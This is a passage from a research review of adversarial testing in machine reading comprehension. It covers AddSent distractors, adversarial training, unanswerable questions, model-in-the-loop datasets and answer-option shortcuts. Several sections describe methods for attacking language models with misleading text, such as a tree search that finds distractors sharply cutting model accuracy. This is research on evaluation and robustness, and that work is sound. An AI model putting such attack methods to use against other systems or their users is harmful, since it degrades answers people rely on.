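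Bowman's broader point holds up better, because later encoder models improved greatly without any training on misleading sentences. Results in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) imply that an ordinary RoBERTa-large scored about 72 F1 on AddSent and 79 on AddOneSent. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 86.5 and 89.1 on the same tests for DeBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, and 65.7 and 74.3 for BERT-base. Its BERT scores are close to those of Zhou, Nie and colleagues, so they are probably averages that include the unaltered questions too. Even if it answered all of those perfectly, DeBERTa-large must have averaged at least 81 on the altered AddSent items, compared with about 54 for BERT-base.

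## Does training on misleading examples make a system robust?

If misleading sentences cause systems to answer incorrectly because SQuAD contains few of them, an obvious remedy is to add some to the training data. Jia and Liang tried this by training one BiDAF network on the ordinary questions alone and another on those questions plus versions with a misleading sentence at the end of the passage. They used AddSent's uncorrected sentences because paying crowdworkers to correct one for every training question would have cost too much.

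Training on misleading sentences raised the network's AddSent score from 34.8 to 70.4 F1 and lowered its score on ordinary questions by less than a point. Jia and Liang then made two superficial changes to the test. They moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and changed the fake answers, using Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean as the fake person. The retrained network scored 39.2 on this version, barely better than the 34.3 of the network that had never trained on misleading sentences.

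Jia and Liang concluded that the network had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. Both rules work perfectly on the altered training items, because the last sentence never contains the answer and the list of fake answers is short enough to learn. Neither rule involves checking whether a sentence answers the question.

### Varying the position and the fake answers

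Because Jia and Liang changed both features at once, their result doesn't show which rule mattered more. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tested the two features separately on a stronger descendant of BiDAF. They also wrote a program, AddSentDiverse, which puts the misleading sentence at a random place in the passage and draws the fake answer at random from SQuAD answers of the same type. Altered items made up 20% of the training data. The scores are F1.

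| Training data | Ordinary questions | Sentence at end (AddSent) | At start | At random | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the misleading sentence mattered much more than its fake answers. Moving the sentence to the start of the passage lowered the score of the network trained with AddSent by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. When Wang and Bansal always put the misleading sentence at the start during training instead, the network scored 79.8 on passages with the sentence at the start but 60.2 on passages with it at the end.

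AddSentDiverse almost eliminated these gaps. But its training data varied the same two features as the tests, and every misleading test sentence came from some version of AddSent. The network no longer relied on position or a fixed list of names, but Wang and Bansal did not test it on other kinds of misleading text.

They also gave the network a signal for each word in the question and passage, indicating whether the other text contained a synonym or antonym of it. With AddSentDiverse training, this raised the AddSent score from 77.0 to 78.9 and recovered most of the loss on ordinary questions. The signal helped less without the misleading examples, probably because overlooking an antonym rarely leads to a wrong answer on ordinary SQuAD. It came from WordNet, the same database that AddSent uses to choose antonyms, so it partly revealed how the program had made the misleading sentences.

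### Adding several sentences

In 2024, Marcus put up to five misleading sentences in each passage. ELECTRA-Small, trained on passages with one misleading sentence at the end, scored 84.2 F1 on test passages of the same form. Its score fell to 34.4 when the test passages had two misleading sentences at the end, and to 24.1 when they had one at the start. On passages with misleading sentences at the start, it did worse than a model that had not been trained on misleading sentences.

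Models trained with four or five distractor sentences did much better. They scored above 75 F1 on passages with zero to five distractors at the end. They also scored above 70 with two to five at the start, a position they had never seen in training. With only one at the start, however, they scored below 40, and Marcus could not explain why. Perhaps the models had learned to reject sentences that were near the end or grouped with similar statements, which would not cover a lone sentence at the start. Since GPT-3.5 wrote all the distractors from the same examples, these results also provide little evidence about other kinds of distractors.

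### What a score of 89.89% means

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) reported that ELECTRA-base did almost as well on AddSent as on ordinary questions after training on a mixture of 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent. It scored 88.4% exact match on AddSent and 90.0% on SQuAD, compared with 68.9% and 85.5% after ordinary training.

They then added a penalty aimed at confusion between names or dates of the same type. Software finds up to five rivals to the correct answer in the passage, such as other people when the answer is a person. If S is the model's score for the correct answer and Sᵢ is its score for rival *i*, the penalty is

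−log [exp(S) / (exp(S) + Σ exp(Sᵢ))]

When one competing answer scores as high as the correct answer, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty approaches zero as the correct answer's score rises above the other's. Training with this penalty and the mixture of data brought the AddSent score to 89.89% and the SQuAD score to 90.73%, although the mixture accounted for 19.5 of the 21 points gained on AddSent.

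These figures are less impressive because the test items were probably not new to the model. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 AddSent items, analyzed errors on 3,560, and did not describe a split between training and test items. Even a random split would be inadequate, because AddSent covers only 1,000 questions and versions of the same question could end up on both sides.

The SQuAD part of the training mixture is also suspicious because it had 10,570 items, exactly the size of the development set used for testing and only about an eighth of the size of the training set. The score on ordinary questions also rose by five points, whereas training on misleading sentences had slightly lowered it in the three earlier experiments. The most likely explanation is that ELECTRA-base was trained on many of the questions used to test it.

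Even without that overlap, AddSent supplied the misleading sentences for both training and testing, so the 89.89% should be compared with the retrained BiDAF's 70.4 on AddSent rather than its 39.2 on the altered test. When Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh added four other kinds of misleading sentence to the training mixture, including explicit negations and wrong numbers, the AddSent score fell slightly, from 88.4% to 86.1%. They left other adversarial datasets to future work.

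### Questions with no answer

Another remedy changes the questions instead of the passages. Every passage in SQuAD 1.1 contains the answer to its question, so a model can choose the best match without checking that it answers the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable when they were not. In one passage, the Colorado Desert is to the east, at the border with Arizona, and the Mexican border is to the south. The question is which desert is to the south near Arizona, and a system should respond that there is no answer. A strong system that scored 86 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 reached only 66 on SQuAD 2.0.

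AddSent's sentences are near misses too, so training a model to reject near misses might help against them. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three encoder models on each version of SQuAD. They then attacked the models by adding a sentence like AddOneSent's to the passages of answerable questions. Neither training set contained such sentences, so the attack was new to all the models. Each cell in the table gives F1 before and after the attack.

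| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 at first seemed to do worse under attack than those trained on SQuAD 1.1, because they often switched to "no answer". The attack caused RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 1.1 to switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions. After training on SQuAD 2.0, it did so on only 8.0%, but it switched to "no answer" on another 20.5%. Often the right answer was its second choice. When Tran and colleagues removed the "no answer" option, models trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 5 to 7 points higher under attack than those trained on SQuAD 1.1.

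That is a real gain against an unseen attack, but it's hard to use because someone has to know beforehand that every question has an answer. The model also loses the ability to abstain, which SQuAD 2.0 was supposed to teach.

Tran and colleagues suspected that the models were finding the sentence most like the question and using it alone to decide whether there was an answer. To test this, they added a misleading sentence to each passage, with "not" inserted before an adjective from the question. For a question about which choice is "typically left independent", the added sentence ends "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The passage still contains the right answer, "encoding". The added sentences lowered the models' scores by 57 to 61 F1 points, most often because the models switched to "no answer". The models had apparently learned a new shortcut from SQuAD 2.0, which was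 to abstain whenever a closely matching sentence contradicts the question. Tran and colleagues gave no negation results for models trained on SQuAD 1.1, so their results do not show how much of the drop is due to SQuAD 2.0.

In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) proposed that the problem came from training data in which a question has either one answer or none. Such data does little to train a model to check for other answers once it has found the best match. They gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, synthetic answer and changed the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The two attacks lowered F1 by an average of 40.7 points before these changes and 13.2 points after. With the new loss function alone, the drop was 41.3 points, so the improvement depended on the second answers.

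The method lowered the average score on unaltered answerable questions from 83.3 to 78.4. Still, its results on the two attacks are better evidence of robustness than a high AddSent score after AddSent training, because the models had not trained on either attack. Both attacks add a single sentence that closely copies the question, though, so they cover a narrow range of misleading text.

### Training language models against distractors

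Researchers have since used language models to write the distractors. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for text that makes a particular model fail. The researchers used multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which had no passage to read, so the distractors went into the questions. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the search works.

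1. For each wrong option, a language model adds text to the question that should make that option tempting.
2. The program discards versions that change the question's meaning or make it too long.
3. The target model answers each remaining version several times, and the program records the share of right answers, *r*.
4. The program picks the version with the highest value of exp(2/*r*)/*d*, where *d* is its depth in the search tree, and adds more text to it. A version succeeds when *r* reaches zero.

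At the same depth, a version that the model gets right half the time has about seven times the value of one it always gets right. The search therefore concentrates on questions that the model already answers inconsistently, while dividing by *d* discourages long chains of additions.

The distractors lowered the accuracy of seven models from 2024 by an average of 45 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 95.3% to 52.9% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Like AddSent's scores, these are close to a worst case. In a separate comparison, distractors generated from a single prompt, with no search, lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 77.4%, while distractors found by the search lowered it to 32.3%.

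Telling the models to focus on the essential question hardly helped, with changes between −1.3 and +2.6 points. Huang and colleagues then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They collected about 1,200 pairs of right and wrong answers to the altered questions and split them into training and test sets. Accuracy on altered questions rose from 19.5% to 68.0% for Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.2% to 44.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 25.7% to 43.2% for Gemma-2-2B.

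Huang and colleagues concluded that the models had become better at ignoring irrelevant text, since the models still made most of their original errors and seemed to have learned few new facts. But the same search produced both the training and test distractors, and the researchers tried no other kind. Each distractor promotes a particular wrong option, so a model could also improve by learning to avoid whichever option the extra text favors, much like BiDAF learning to reject "Jeff Dean".

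A fixed set of distractors also gets easier as a model learns. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had one model both write misleading hints and solve mathematics problems. The model first tries each problem eight times without a hint. It then writes two hints and tries the problem eight times with each. The reward for a hint is how much it lowers the success rate. If the model succeeds on seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If it succeeds on only one of eight attempts without a hint, the reward cannot exceed 0.125, so the largest rewards come from problems it can normally solve. The model also trains on solving the problems, with and without hints.

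This raised Qwen3-4B's average score without hints on seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 58.0. A standard training method with the same budget reached 52.1. Fixed hints helped less, even when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. Hints from the trained 4B model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points.

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tested their model on distractors from another source, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote them using prompts unrelated to those in training. Two of the three test sets were outside mathematics. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the drop in accuracy caused by distractors was 9.4 for the original Qwen3-4B and 4.9 for the trained model. On OpenBookQA, the drops were 19.0 and 16.2. On elementary mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences, the drop was about 3 for both models.

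These gains are modest, but they carried over to unfamiliar distractors and subjects. It is less clear whether the misleading hints caused them. A model trained with helpful hints also improved on MMLU, where its drop was 7.5, and Zhang and colleagues did not run these tests on the model given the same amount of standard training without hints.

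## Are questions written to defeat a model better tests of reading?

AddSent makes one kind of misleading text, and a model can learn to recognize it. People can look for other weaknesses, so from about 2019 several research groups paid crowdworkers to write questions that a particular model got wrong. LAMBADA and HotpotQA had filtered out easy items only after collection, whereas a worker with a model in the loop sees at once whether the model answered correctly and can try again if it did.

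### Three opponents of increasing strength

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected questions this way three times, using SQuAD's format and a stronger model each time.

1. A worker reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the question from the same passage.
3. A program calculates the F1 between the two answers. Above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again. The threshold is low so that a model that answers "New York City" instead of "New York" still wins.
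4. Otherwise the worker wins, and the question goes into the dataset.
5. For the development and test sets, three other people answer the question. It stays only if at least one of them gives the original answer.

For the invented Harl passage, the question "When did Harl build its first lighthouse?" probably wouldn't defeat the model, because the passage uses almost the same words. "When could ships near Harl steer by a light again?" is more likely to defeat it, since the question shares few words with the answer sentence and the passage contains two dates.

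Workers wrote questions to defeat three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. For each model, they wrote 12,000 questions that it answered incorrectly, including 10,000 for training. The collection, now known as AdversarialQA, cost about $27,000.

| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Human F1 on the new questions | F1 of the same model, retrained |
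|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 78.5 | 21.3 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 76.9 | 29.4 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 73.7 | 26.7 |

Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people. The checkers in step 5 rejected more of them, 17% of the RoBERTa set compared with 12% of the BiDAF set, so some of the added difficulty may be ambiguity. The human scores are not comparable with the 91.2 on SQuAD's leaderboard because they were calculated by comparing one person's answer with a single reference.

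The last column gives the scores of each model after it was retrained on the same data from a different random starting point. The original models scored between 5 and 6 F1 on the questions workers had used to defeat them, and the retrained models scored at least 21, so the workers had partly been exploiting quirks of a single training run.

Still, the questions did require more reading. Bartolo and colleagues labeled 100 questions from each set by hand and found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of the SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written to defeat BiDAF. The new questions relied more on paraphrase, outside knowledge and combining facts. They also reflected the weaknesses of the model they were written against. Comparison questions made up 11% of the BiDAF set, but 1% of the BERT set and 3% of the RoBERTa set, probably because BiDAF was worse at them.

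### What models learned from the harder questions

Bartolo and colleagues then trained models on 10,000 questions from each set and tested them on all the others. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores.

| Trained on | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

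Training on questions written to defeat BiDAF, a far weaker model, helped RoBERTa on the RoBERTa set almost as much as training on questions written to defeat RoBERTa itself. So a dataset can remain useful for training after the model it was written to defeat is obsolete. BERT showed a similar pattern, but BiDAF learned almost nothing. After training on the BiDAF set, it scored 11.6 on that set and 20.9 on SQuAD.

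Training RoBERTa only on adversarial questions lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD questions, by 2.8 points with the set written to defeat BiDAF and by 10.7 with the set written to defeat RoBERTa. Adding the full SQuAD training set fixed this. After training on SQuAD and the three adversarial sets together, RoBERTa scored 86.9 on SQuAD and 74.1 on the BiDAF set. The latter was only four points below the human score, so the BiDAF set left little room to measure further improvement when it was released.

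### DROP and Quoref

Two earlier datasets used a model in the loop to steer workers toward a particular skill. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that require simple operations such as subtracting, counting or sorting. They chose passages full of numbers, many of them reports of American football games, and accepted only questions that BiDAF got wrong. One passage says that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. When asked how much more than the estimate the painting sold for, BiDAF answered "$16.3 million".

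DROP has 96,567 questions. An answer gets zero F1 if its numbers differ from those in the correct answer, so "September 1976" gets no credit, instead of half, when the correct answer is "September 1876". BERT scored 32.7 F1 and human experts 96.4, but much of this gap came from the answer format. BERT could only copy spans from the passage, while about 62% of development-set answers were numbers, many of which a reader has to calculate. BERT scored 14.8 on questions with numerical answers and 70.1 on those whose answer was a single span. A network that Dua and colleagues designed to count, add and subtract scored 47.0 overall.

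Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) built *Quoref* to test coreference resolution. One question asks for the Byzantine name of the game that Emperor Basil I excelled at. The passage says he excelled at "it", so a reader has to trace "it" back to *tzykanion*, a form of polo. Workers could submit a question only if a BERT model trained on SQuAD got it wrong. In a sample of 100 questions, 78 required resolving coreference.

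That BERT model would have scored about zero on the finished dataset. A BERT model trained on Quoref itself scored 66.4 F1, compared with 70.5 for XLNet and 93.4 for humans. Part of the improvement may come from a new shortcut, choosing the first or most frequently mentioned entity. Such an entity was the answer to 51% of the questions that BERT got right, but only 12% of those it got wrong. A filter can remove only the shortcuts that its model uses, and training on SQuAD does little to make a model favor the main character of a film plot. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) later introduced a test set with fewer such biases, and the best Quoref models did considerably worse on it.

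### A benchmark with a moving opponent

A fixed model becomes outdated as a target for adversarial questions, so *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing it regularly. On the Dynabench web platform, people try to fool a current model, others check their examples, and the examples then help train the next model. For question answering, AdversarialQA was the first round, and the second round used a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs uploaded models and also measures their speed and memory use, and *Dynatask* (2022) made it easier for other researchers to set up tasks.

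Dynabench reports a validated error rate, the share of all examples that fool the model and pass the human check. In 2021 it was 33.7% for question answering. The rate depends on the writers' skill and persistence as well as on the model.

Kiela and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks stop being useful too quickly and reveal too little about the worst cases, which matter most when a system does critical work. Bowman and Dahl (2021), who criticize the method of writing questions to defeat a model, nevertheless give a statistical argument for hard questions in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They point out that reliably detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

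Even so, Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good benchmark. They object that the filter removes questions testing skills the opponent has already mastered, even if the task needs those skills. It also favors new models that differ from the opponent, because the dataset leaves out questions that the opponent got right and a new model would get wrong.

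AdversarialQA has a small example of the second problem, where the model that scores higher depends on which one the workers were trying to fool. After training on all four sets, RoBERTa beat BERT by 65.1 to 62.2 on the questions written against BERT, but BERT beat RoBERTa by 54.2 to 52.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models as opponents and testing on every earlier round as well as on ordinary data. They concede that no opponent can stand in for models that don't exist yet. Bowman and Dahl would rather keep an ordinary benchmark and hold occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. This seems fairer, since every system faces questions aimed at it, but people have to write new questions each time.

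### A randomized comparison

Adversarial datasets usually differ from ordinary ones in their passages, workers and instructions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of writing questions against a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA or with no model. All workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it.

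The researchers built three training sets from the passages with at least one question that fooled BERT. The first contains all the questions that fooled it. For each passage, the second contains the same number of random questions from the same group, and the third contains the same number from the group without a model. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa trained on each set. The last row is an average calculated from the published scores on 12 datasets, including DROP, NewsQA and TriviaQA.

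| Tested on | No model in the loop | Written against BERT, random choice | Only those that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, BERT set | 32.1 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa set | 23.4 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| DROP | 38.9 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| NewsQA | 61.9 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 57.5 | 55.6 | 51.0 |

Training on questions written to fool a model raised scores on adversarial tests, including DROP, but usually lowered them on other tests. On average, having workers try to fool BERT lowered scores by about 2 points, and keeping only the questions that fooled it lowered them by nearly 5 more. One likely reason is that a question with a wrong recorded answer can also count as fooling the model, so keeping only questions that fooled it raises the share of mistakes. People checked only about a fifth of the questions in this study.

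A poor training set can still be a good test, so these scores don't settle whether adversarial questions measure reading better. The mix of questions is more direct evidence. Across three sets of the same size, 148 questions began with "when" in the development set written without a model, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Writers were assigned to groups at random, so the model in the loop must have caused most of this shift. Bowman and Dahl feared this loss of coverage, but guessing by answer type works best on dates, so some of the lost questions may have been poor tests.

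### What the writers noticed

In 2022 a workshop asked each team to write 100 questions against a strong model on Dynabench. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), who all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, describe their work as annotators in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They had 45 clean successes by Dynabench's count. Working alone, they needed about 25 minutes for each. The crowdworkers who wrote questions against RoBERTa for *Beat the AI* had taken about 11 minutes to write up to five that beat the model.

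In ten other cases, the annotators judged the model's answer wrong, but it counted as a model win because its F1 score passed the threshold. For example, when asked what Eric Fellner was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the correct answer was a sequel to that film. The model's answer matched four of the six scored words in the correct answer, giving an F1 of 0.8.

The model was good at questions about names, even when the passage contained several competing names. It did worse on questions that needed separate parts of the passage or asked for both "what" and "why". The annotators also learned to exploit its tendency to give short answers. For example, they asked for the "full location" of a television plot because the model would answer "South Pacific Ocean" and leave out the mysterious island. That question tests how much text the model copies more than whether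 it understood the passage. The annotators considered many of the questions that defeated the model unnatural and probably unhelpful for real use.

### Telling hard questions from bad ones

Language models made this problem worse, because writers who cannot beat a model fairly may write vague questions instead. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) studied this with trivia questions in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*. Trivia questions have no passage, so they test knowledge more than reading, but judging them involves the same difficulty.

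Twelve teams wrote 399 questions, and 184 of these were edited and used in a contest between eight human teams and four machines, including ChatGPT. Of the questions written by experienced trivia writers, 57% were acceptable, compared with 38% of those written by college students. One rejected question asked for a film about "one of the most popular and well-known icons in video games", a description that is a matter of opinion.

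The researchers analyzed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a skill β for each contestant, and a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ for each question. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

A contestant whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The larger γ is, the more steeply that chance rises with skill. When γ is close to zero, everyone has about a 50% chance, so the question can't be used to tell who is better. A good adversarial question should be harder for machines than for people and have a high γ.

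With only 12 contestants, however, the estimates were weak. The highest γ among the published examples is 0.193. On the study's skill scale, which runs from −1 to 1, this means the best contestant's chance of answering that question correctly is less than ten percentage points higher than the worst contestant's. A low γ also doesn't prove that a question is vague. A clear question about who could turn men to stone with a glance (Medusa) had a γ of 0.003.

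A follow-up by the same group, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, used 9,347 human responses and ten models. It combines the estimates for each question into one score:

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here μ is the chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the chance that skilled models do, κ measures discriminability, and δ is the disagreement among human experts. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the state or the country, so skill should matter little, which makes γ and μ small and the score close to zero whatever δ is. But a question so vague that everyone fails it can look the same as a very hard one.

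The group's own dataset, AdvQA, scored 0.31, ahead of 0.13 for TrickMe, an older set of adversarial trivia. AdvQA had an advantage because its writers earned rewards based on AdvScore. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four datasets against the models of 2020, but its score then fell sharply through 2024. The other two, Bamboogle and FM2, have had negative scores since 2022, which means skilled models were more likely than skilled people to answer their questions correctly.

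## Can multiple-choice reading tests be passed without reading?

Crowdworkers who try to fool a model often write vague or unnatural questions. Teachers and testing companies also write hard questions, for exams that measure how well people read. Most of these exam questions are multiple-choice, so each one needs several wrong answers that sound right. If the wrong answers are badly written, a test-taker can find the right one without reading the passage.

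### How wrong options give themselves away

Here is an invented item with no passage:

> Why did the council close the Mill Road swimming pool?
> (a) Nobody in the town ever liked swimming.
> (b) Repairs to the roof would have been cheap.
> (c) Repairs to the roof would have cost more than the council could afford that year.
> (d) A hospital needed the land.

The best guess is (c). Option (a) is so extreme that one keen swimmer would disprove it. Options (b) and (c) contradict each other, which suggests that the writer made one by reversing the other. Of the two, (b) is less likely because cheap repairs are an implausible reason to close a pool. Option (d) is possible, but (c) is longer and more specific. Right answers often are, because the writer has to make them exactly true. Someone who has the passage can also scan it for "hospital" and reject (d) if the word is missing.

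Length is a weak cue on its own. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, found that always choosing the longest option was right for 29% of questions in RACE, a large set of Chinese school exams, compared with 25% for guessing. Implausible options can help more. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, give the example of a question about the name of Mina's sister, where one of the four options, David, can be ruled out without the passage because it is usually a man's name.

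*STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) gives rules meant to make the right answer harder to guess from the options alone. The options should be about the same length, and no wrong option should be the opposite of the right answer. If three options have similar wording, the fourth should not be right more often than the others. Of the three wrong options, one reflects a misreading of the part of the passage that contains the answer, another draws on a different part, and the third sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

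OneStopQA, a set of 486 questions about *Guardian* articles, follows these rules. Without the passage, RoBERTa answered 37.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.1% on RACE. But it could still use the passage to eliminate options. Given the passage without the question, it chose the unsupported option only 2.4% of the time and scored 68.8%, higher than its 60.8% on RACE. It may have rejected the unsupported option because that option's words were missing from the passage, or it may have used more than word matching.

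### RACE without the passage or the question

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18 because they wanted questions that required more reasoning than those in earlier datasets. They collected the exams from three public websites, removed duplicate passages and items that depended on pictures or tables, and kept 97,687 questions about 27,933 passages. Teachers had written the options in their own words, so a system could not just copy a phrase from the passage. Crowdworkers judged that 59% of a sample of questions required reasoning, compared with about 21% in SQuAD.

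Some questions can be answered from outside knowledge. The paper's sample passage tells how a girl who could not afford to collect a letter gave Sir Rowland Hill the idea for the penny stamp. Two of the five questions ask where the first stamp was made and who thought of using stamps, so anyone who knows a little postal history can answer them without reading the story.

A weak network had already scored above chance on RACE with only the first word of each question. Si and colleagues trained the much stronger BERT-large on data with parts removed or the words shuffled. The scores are percentages of correct answers. DREAM contains dialogues from English exams, and MCScript contains short narratives about everyday activities.

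| Training data | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 62.8 |
| Passage shuffled | 63.2 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| Question shuffled | 72.7 | 62.5 | 86.7 | 50.5 |
| Passage removed | 48.1 | 51.5 | 76.8 | 41.9 |
| Question removed | 57.7 | 57.8 | 84.5 | 62.2 |
| Both removed | 41.9 | 45.3 | 72.5 | 41.5 |
| Random guess | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

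Si and colleagues concluded that BERT mainly learns which keywords lead to the right option and does not need correct word order. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they left the test items intact. A BERT model trained on shuffled passages had already learned about word order in pretraining and could use that knowledge on the unshuffled test passages. Berzak and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by removing the same parts in both training and testing. Their RoBERTa model scored 82.9% on RACE with the full input, 47.1% without the passage and 40.0% with only the options.

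Another experiment by Si and colleagues gives better evidence of keyword matching. They trained BERT normally, then replaced each wrong option in the test with the shuffled words of a sentence from the passage. A person could easily pick the right answer because it was the only readable option. BERT's accuracy fell to 43.3% on the high school part of RACE and to 14.5% on MCScript, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead added the shuffled words of the question and the wrong options to the end of the passage, the high school score fell to 34.5%.

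### Do people and models guess the same questions?

Without the passage, crowdworkers in Berzak and colleagues' study guessed 39.3% of a sample of RACE questions correctly, and RoBERTa guessed about 47%. Only 18% of the questions were guessed correctly by both, about the overlap expected if their correct guesses were unrelated (0.39 × 0.47 ≈ 0.18). Berzak and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned statistical patterns in the training questions that people could not spot.

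Liusie and colleagues found much more agreement when they looked at the questions a model was most sure about. They trained ELECTRA without passages on RACE++, a larger version of RACE. It scored 57.3%, compared with 85.0% for a version with passages. To measure the passage-free model's certainty on each question, they calculated an effective number of options from the probabilities *pᵢ* it gave to the four answers:

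N = 2^H, where H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

N is 4 if the model assigns equal probability to all four options, and 2 if it rules out two and splits the probability equally between the others. Graduate students without the passage were right 92% of the time on the 100 questions with the lowest N, and 32% of the time on the 100 with the highest. So at least some of the questions that a model can easily guess are easy for people to guess too.

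Some of what the model learned also worked on other tests. After training on RACE++ without passages, it scored 54.0% without passages on CosmosQA, a reading test that requires common sense. That score is too high to come only from quirks of the Chinese exams. Liusie and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can also beat chance without the passage on QuALITY, which has much longer texts.

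Some questions on professional exams can also be answered without the passage. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports passage-free scores between 48.6% and 51.4% on Cambridge exams at four levels of difficulty. With the passage, scores ranged from 90.4% at the easiest level to 56.9% at the second hardest, where the passage added only 5.5 points.

Many RACE questions are faulty as well as guessable. For 18.3% of the sampled RACE questions, all three of Berzak and colleagues' judges said there was no single correct answer, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA. Berzak and colleagues estimated that a perfect reader could score only about 89% on RACE. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) also found, in *EMBRACE*, that many RACE questions did not meet basic requirements for a reading test.

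### ReClor's easy and hard questions

*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses logic questions from the GMAT and LSAT, the admission tests for American business and law schools. In one question, drivers who choose to use headlights in good visibility have fewer collisions, yet making headlights compulsory at all times does not reduce collisions overall. The correct explanation is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it.

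ReClor has 6,138 multiple-choice questions, 91% of them from real exams. The exam questions had five options, and Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four. The remaining options still contained clues to the right answer. In the training set, right options were slightly longer, averaging 23.1 words or word pieces compared with 21.8 for wrong ones. Options containing "motive" were right 65% of the time and those containing "thereby" 56%, though each word occurred only about two dozen times and the researchers had selected the words with the highest rates.

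They then split the 1,000 test questions according to whether models could answer them from the options alone.

1. They trained five models (GPT, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) on the options, without the passage or question.
2. They trained each model four times from different random starting points.
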